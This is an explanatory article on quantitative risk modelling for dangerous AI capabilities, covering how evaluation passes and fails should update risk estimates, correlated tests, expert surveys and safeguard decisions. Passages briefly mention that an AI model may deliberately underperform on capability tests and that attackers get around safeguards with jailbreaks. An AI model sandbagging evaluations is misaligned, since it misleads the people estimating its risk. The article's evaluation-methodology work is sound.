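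A ladder of tests is most useful if developers decide in advance what they will do at each level. Righetti distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards and when it needs them to work reliably. Classifiers against chemical and biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a model passing a fairly easy test may be a good reason to start building them. A company that waited for a positive result from a laboratory trial would have to delay its next release or run the model without adequate protection until the classifiers were ready.

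## How should a risk model weight a pass?

A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm to expect from an AI system, as a probability or as an amount of damage per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. For misuse, the method multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If 100 criminal groups made five attempts each, 2% of attempts succeeded and each success cost $1 million, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If AI raised the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would rise to $15 million.

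With a rule-out evaluation, the modeller first needs the probability that the AI model has the dangerous capability at all. The overall risk is then an average of two cases:

- probability of harm = (probability that the model is dangerous × probability of harm with a dangerous model) + (probability that the model is harmless × probability of harm with a harmless model)

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% with a dangerous model and 0.3% with a harmless one, since people could cause a catastrophe without AI. If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the overall risk is 0.47%. In the worked example, a pass raises the chance of danger to 18% and the overall risk to 0.60%, while a fail lowers the risk to 0.31%. A modeller who put the chance of danger at 50% after the same pass would report a risk of 1.15%, nearly twice the 0.60% in the worked example.

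### Four treatments

The table shows what four treatments of a pass do to a model that starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous.

| Treatment | Probability of danger after one pass | After five passes on tests of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jump of 20 percentage points | 30% | 110% |
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 18% | 18% if the modeller counts them once, 78% if separately |
| Lower bound on capability | Depends on trends and other evidence | No further change |
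| Precautionary assumption | 100% | 100% |

A fixed jump is easy to explain, and a developer who agreed to it in advance can't easily argue it away after an unwelcome result. But it ignores how often harmless models pass. In the worked example, 10% of models are dangerous and about 55% pass. Even if every dangerous model passed, they would make up only 18% of the models that pass. The general limit is:

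- highest possible probability of danger after a pass = probability of danger before the test ÷ probability of passing

A modeller who starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous and plans to raise it to 50% after a pass is therefore inconsistent. If half of the models that pass were dangerous, at least 27% of all models would be dangerous, not 10%. Repeated increases make the error worse, and five increases of 20 points would take the probability from 10% to an impossible 110%.

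A likelihood ratio avoids these problems because it accounts for both of the test's error rates, and Bayes' rule never produces a probability above 100%. But developers have rarely measured those error rates. A modeller might calculate the probability of danger for each plausible rate and then average the results, which overstates the danger. Suppose the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The probability of danger after a pass would be 11% at the lower rate and 52% at the higher one, which average to 31%. The modeller should instead average the false-alarm rates to 50% before updating, which gives the correct answer of 18%. The two methods differ because a pass is also evidence that the false-alarm rate is low.

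Likelihood ratios also go out of date. In the earlier example with an error-free test, the false-alarm rate was 46% for one model and 93% for a later, more capable one, so the ratio for a pass fell from 2.2 to 1.1. A modeller who keeps using 2.2 for the later model will double their estimate of the odds of danger because of a result that is almost uninformative.

A modeller who treats a pass as a lower bound assumes nothing about how far above the rule-out threshold a model is. They remove the part of the estimate below the threshold and use other evidence for the rest. This works well for a long run of passes, because repeating the same pass doesn't change the estimate.

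A modeller should not use the bound as the estimate. In the earlier example of models that improve in small steps, the sixth model to pass was already dangerous, but the test showed only that it was above 0. A modeller who entered 0 would wrongly treat it as safe, and could avoid this error by following the trend in past gains.

Trends can also mislead, because a trend may come from general benchmarks while the dangerous ability could be growing faster or slower. Once those benchmarks saturate, they can no longer measure further progress.

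A developer that makes a precautionary assumption acts as if the model has the capability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If the assumption is wrong, the developer usually ends up with some unnecessary safeguards.

But the assumption is misleading as an estimate. In the example above, it puts the yearly risk at 2% instead of 0.60%. It also gives every later model the same 100%, so the modeller can't tell whether a new release is more likely to be dangerous than the last.

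Several cautious assumptions can also combine to make an estimate far too pessimistic. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A modeller who enters 90% for each step, to be safe, will get 59%.

It is better for a risk model to make a cautious assumption once and label it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest that future models multiply the risk by the chance of an attacker getting that access, which would make the cautious assumption a single number that someone can replace.

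### Counting related passes separately

The 78% in the table above comes from applying a likelihood ratio of 2 five times, which is right only if the tests are independent. If all five measure the same skill, the ratio should be applied only once, which gives 18%.

Most sets of tests fall somewhere between these extremes. For each new test, the modeller needs a ratio that takes account of the earlier results:

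- likelihood ratio of the next pass = chance that a dangerous model passes, given the earlier passes ÷ chance that a harmless model passes, given the earlier passes

For example, suppose every dangerous model passes every test. Half of the harmless models are strong in biology and pass each test 95% of the time, while the other half pass 5% of the time. Any single test then has a false-alarm rate of 50%, so one pass doubles the odds that a model is dangerous. But a harmless model that has passed one test is probably one of those strong in biology, so it has a 90.5% chance of passing the next. The second pass therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.1. All five passes together multiply the odds by about 2.6, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to 22%.

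The error could be large. Opus 4.6 passed seven of the research-automation tests in Anthropic's system card. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2 and a modeller counted them separately, a 10% chance that the model could automate entry-level research would rise to 93%. But most of these tests involve writing code and improving it to raise a score, so a model that does well on one is likely to do well on the others, even if it struggles with the rest of a researcher's job.

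Counting passes separately can also offset much of the reassurance from a fail. Suppose a model passes four tests of biological knowledge but fails a test of a different skill that the dangerous task requires, and the fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.04. Counting the four passes separately gives a 6.6% probability of danger, compared with 0.9% if the four tests measure the same knowledge and are counted once.

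Each quantity in SaferAI's risk models currently depends on a single benchmark. Murray and colleagues hope to combine several benchmarks using latent-variable models, which estimate a hidden ability from related scores. They also warn that all of an AI model's scores could be too low if testers don't bring out its full ability or if it deliberately underperforms. They expect the probability of this to matter more than any other quantity in a risk model that includes it. So if an AI model fails several tests run with the same inadequate tools, a risk model shouldn't count each failure as separate reassurance.

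### When a pass doesn't change the decision

A developer can learn something from a pass and still have no reason to change its plans. Suppose safeguards are worth their cost when a model is more than 5% likely to be dangerous. This would be true if a dangerous model released without safeguards caused, on average, 20 times as much damage as the safeguards cost, and the safeguards prevented all of it.

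A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous needs safeguards before testing. A pass raises the probability to 18%, so the model still needs them. Only a fail, which would lower the probability to 0.4%, could remove the need for them.

The test was still worth running because the model might have failed. In the worked example, 45% of models fail, and the developer can release those without safeguards at little risk. After subtracting the expected damage from the few dangerous models among them, the average saving is 41% of the cost of the safeguards, so the developer should be willing to pay up to that amount for the test.

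As harmless models improve, the test loses this value. If 90% of them pass, the average saving drops to about 5% of the safeguards' cost. If more than about 96% pass, the probability of danger stays above 5% even after a fail, so the test can no longer affect the decision.

If a model's probability of danger starts between 2.6% and 5%, a pass raises it above the 5% threshold and can change the decision. Other decisions have different thresholds. A developer that would cancel a release only if the probability of danger were above 50% wouldn't cancel it at 18%.

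Under this rule, a model needs safeguards only if someone has a reason to put its probability of danger above 5%. This answers the objection that the rule presumes every untested model is dangerous. A small model that is weaker than several others already in harmless public use might start at 0.5%. Even a pass would raise that only to about 1%, so the developer could release it without safeguards.

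The objection is stronger when every available test is saturated. A developer that starts with a 10% risk estimate then has no realistic way to get it below 5% for a harmless model, and its users must accept filters that may be unnecessary. To remove the filters with any confidence, the developer needs a new test that harmless models often fail.

A rule based on probability also depends on who chooses the starting estimate. Two reasonable experts might put the same model at 2% and 10% before testing. After a pass, their estimates would be about 4% and 18%, on opposite sides of the line. Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk estimates. Risk estimates still help in deciding how much protection is worthwhile, but the developer should publish the starting estimate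 and the reasons for it before the test.

The opposite objection is that developers could delay safeguards indefinitely if a pass raises the risk estimate only slightly. Suppose a company's policy requires safeguards only when the estimated probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 50%. If the company starts every new model at 10% and counts related passes once, each model will end at 18% and the policy will never require safeguards. In the meantime, saturated tests can leave a company relying on softer evidence, such as Anthropic's staff survey.

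This company's first mistake is waiting for 50% before adding safeguards. If safeguards are worth adding at 5%, the company is going without them at up to ten times that probability. Its second mistake is returning to 10% for each new model. If the previous model ended at 18% and the new one is more capable, the new one should start above 18% unless there is other evidence that it is safer. The company could also promise to add safeguards if, after three months, say, it has not found a test that the model fails.

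### What have experts concluded from test results?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular level of ability.

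The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. Some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

A fivefold increase gives the result much more weight than a pass has in the worked example. If a score matters only as evidence that a dangerous capability is present, it can't multiply the risk by more than its likelihood ratio, so the experts' answers imply a ratio of at least 5. A higher ratio is reasonable because matching the best team is harder than reaching the experts' average, which Anthropic uses as its rule-out threshold on this test. But most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. They may have taken a match by early 2026 as a sign that AI was progressing faster in general, and raised their estimates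 partly for that reason.

AI had already reached it. In April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. A modeller who took the experts' answers literally would then have raised the risk to 1.5%.

In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, however, the median estimate for 2028 was still only 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. The later group had also seen the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, and most had lowered their estimates slightly. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to raise a risk estimate by a fixed amount when a model achieves a result, based on what experts said when that result was hypothetical.

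The median expert in the first survey also gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is lower than the 1.5% for the virology questions, although making the virus is far more direct evidence of danger. The difference is small, but modellers who use such estimates should ask the experts to compare the scenarios side by side.

The same experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. They therefore thought precautions could remove most of the added risk, even if a model had the dangerous ability.

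Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) uses a more direct method. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the paper estimates how much the risk of an attack would rise if, for instance, AI increased the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The modeller still has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, but no longer has to guess how well a quiz score predicts success in a laboratory.

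SaferAI tried to link benchmark scores to attacks one step at a time. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and needs to develop and install malware (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). Without AI, the group had a 25% chance of success.

The experts saw five hacking tasks from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each task, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task their AI could solve. They put that chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that saturated Cybench.

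The range at the top of the scale comes largely from two discussion groups disagreeing. After the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, three experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75% for the hardest task, and two in the other group both gave 38%. The more worried group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The other group thought real malware development was too messy for success on isolated puzzles to mean much.

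If everything else in a risk model stayed the same, one group's answers would roughly triple the expected damage and the other's would multiply it by 1.5. A more precise Cybench score wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups were already assuming the same result. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more challenges of this kind won't help. They recommend uplift studies and combinations of tests with different weaknesses. The workshop lasted only two hours, and some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had raised their estimates.

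SaferAI's later study covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. It compares the risk without AI to the risk with the best AI of the time and to the risk with AI that can do every task in Cybench and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws). Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used estimates from a language model playing five different specialists.

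In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it, and it rose significantly again for AI that saturated the benchmarks. The human experts also became less certain as the AI improved, and a few very high estimates pulled up their average. Murray and colleagues explain that people find it harder to judge abilities nobody has yet observed. The simulated experts didn't become steadily less certain. Their estimates of the added risk in the ransomware scenario were much lower than the human experts' estimates, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

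Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method also calls for benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. Cybench met this condition when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of it, but Opus 4.6 reached 93% in February 2026, two months after the study appeared. Any later model that saturates Cybench will get the same estimate from that benchmark, whether it is slightly or far better than Opus 4.6.

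### A procedure for a modeller

Before a test, the modeller should write down the decision it will inform, the current estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, and the probability that would change the decision. The table lists what to record about the test itself.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of the capability threshold | The estimate applies only to that definition of danger |
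| The rule-out threshold and when the developer set it | A developer could choose a convenient line after seeing earlier scores |
| The sensitivity and false-alarm rate, with ranges and sources | They determine the likelihood ratio |
| The skill the test measures, and other tests of that skill | Related passes should count once |
| The model version, tools, token cap and number of attempts | A fail applies only to these conditions |
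| Whether the model could have seen the answers in training | Memorised answers raise the false-alarm rate |
| The expected chance of a pass | It limits how much a pass can raise the probability of danger |

A threshold's wording matters because developers change it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help attackers, which the old definition covered, but don't meet the new definition. A modeller who applied an old estimate to the new threshold would overstate the chance that a model had crossed it.

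The record for Opus 4.6 on the virology troubleshooting questions would group the test with the two long virology tasks, which probably draw on some of the same knowledge. It would have no error rates, because Anthropic hasn't published any. The expected chance of a pass would be close to 100%, since Opus 4.5 had already passed easily.

The modeller should stop updating on a test when a pass is almost certain. If the chance of a pass is 98%, a pass can raise a 10% probability of danger to at most 10.2%. The modeller should then treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability and estimate the rest from trends, trials and real-world use. The test is worth running again only if a fail could change a decision or reveal a problem. If a more capable model unexpectedly fails a test that weaker models passed, the modeller should look for a fault in the test, poor elicitation or deliberate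 underperformance before lowering the estimate.

Which evidence to seek next depends on the decision. In the previous section's ladder of tests, a model that has passed the easy test has an 18% chance of being dangerous. If it then fails the middle test, the probability drops to 5.4%, which is slightly too high to release it without safeguards under the 5% rule. If the middle test caught 82% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a fail would lower the probability to 4.8%. That small improvement in sensitivity would be worth seeking because it would change the release decision.

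The realistic trial at the top of that ladder wouldn't justify removing safeguards, because even a fail would leave a 13% chance that the model is dangerous. But it could be the best choice for a developer deciding whether to withhold the model, since a pass would raise that chance to 77%. Before anyone pays for a test, a modeller should work out the probability of danger after a pass and after a fail, and choose a test that could change the decision.

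If experts disagree about what a score means, they need evidence from people using the model. The number and independence of those people matter. In its review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that only three experts had given feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had not asked outside organisations for a preliminary assessment. A few more experts, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, would probably add more information than another automated chemistry test.

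The modeller should also test the risk model. Murray and colleagues sent 12 probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, after deliberately changing three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues also propose comparing predictions with real attacks. One of their risk models covers attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data. It predicts that the number of these attacks per criminal group will increase substantially once AI saturates BountyBench. If AI reaches that level and security companies see no increase, the modeller should give a high BountyBench score less weight.
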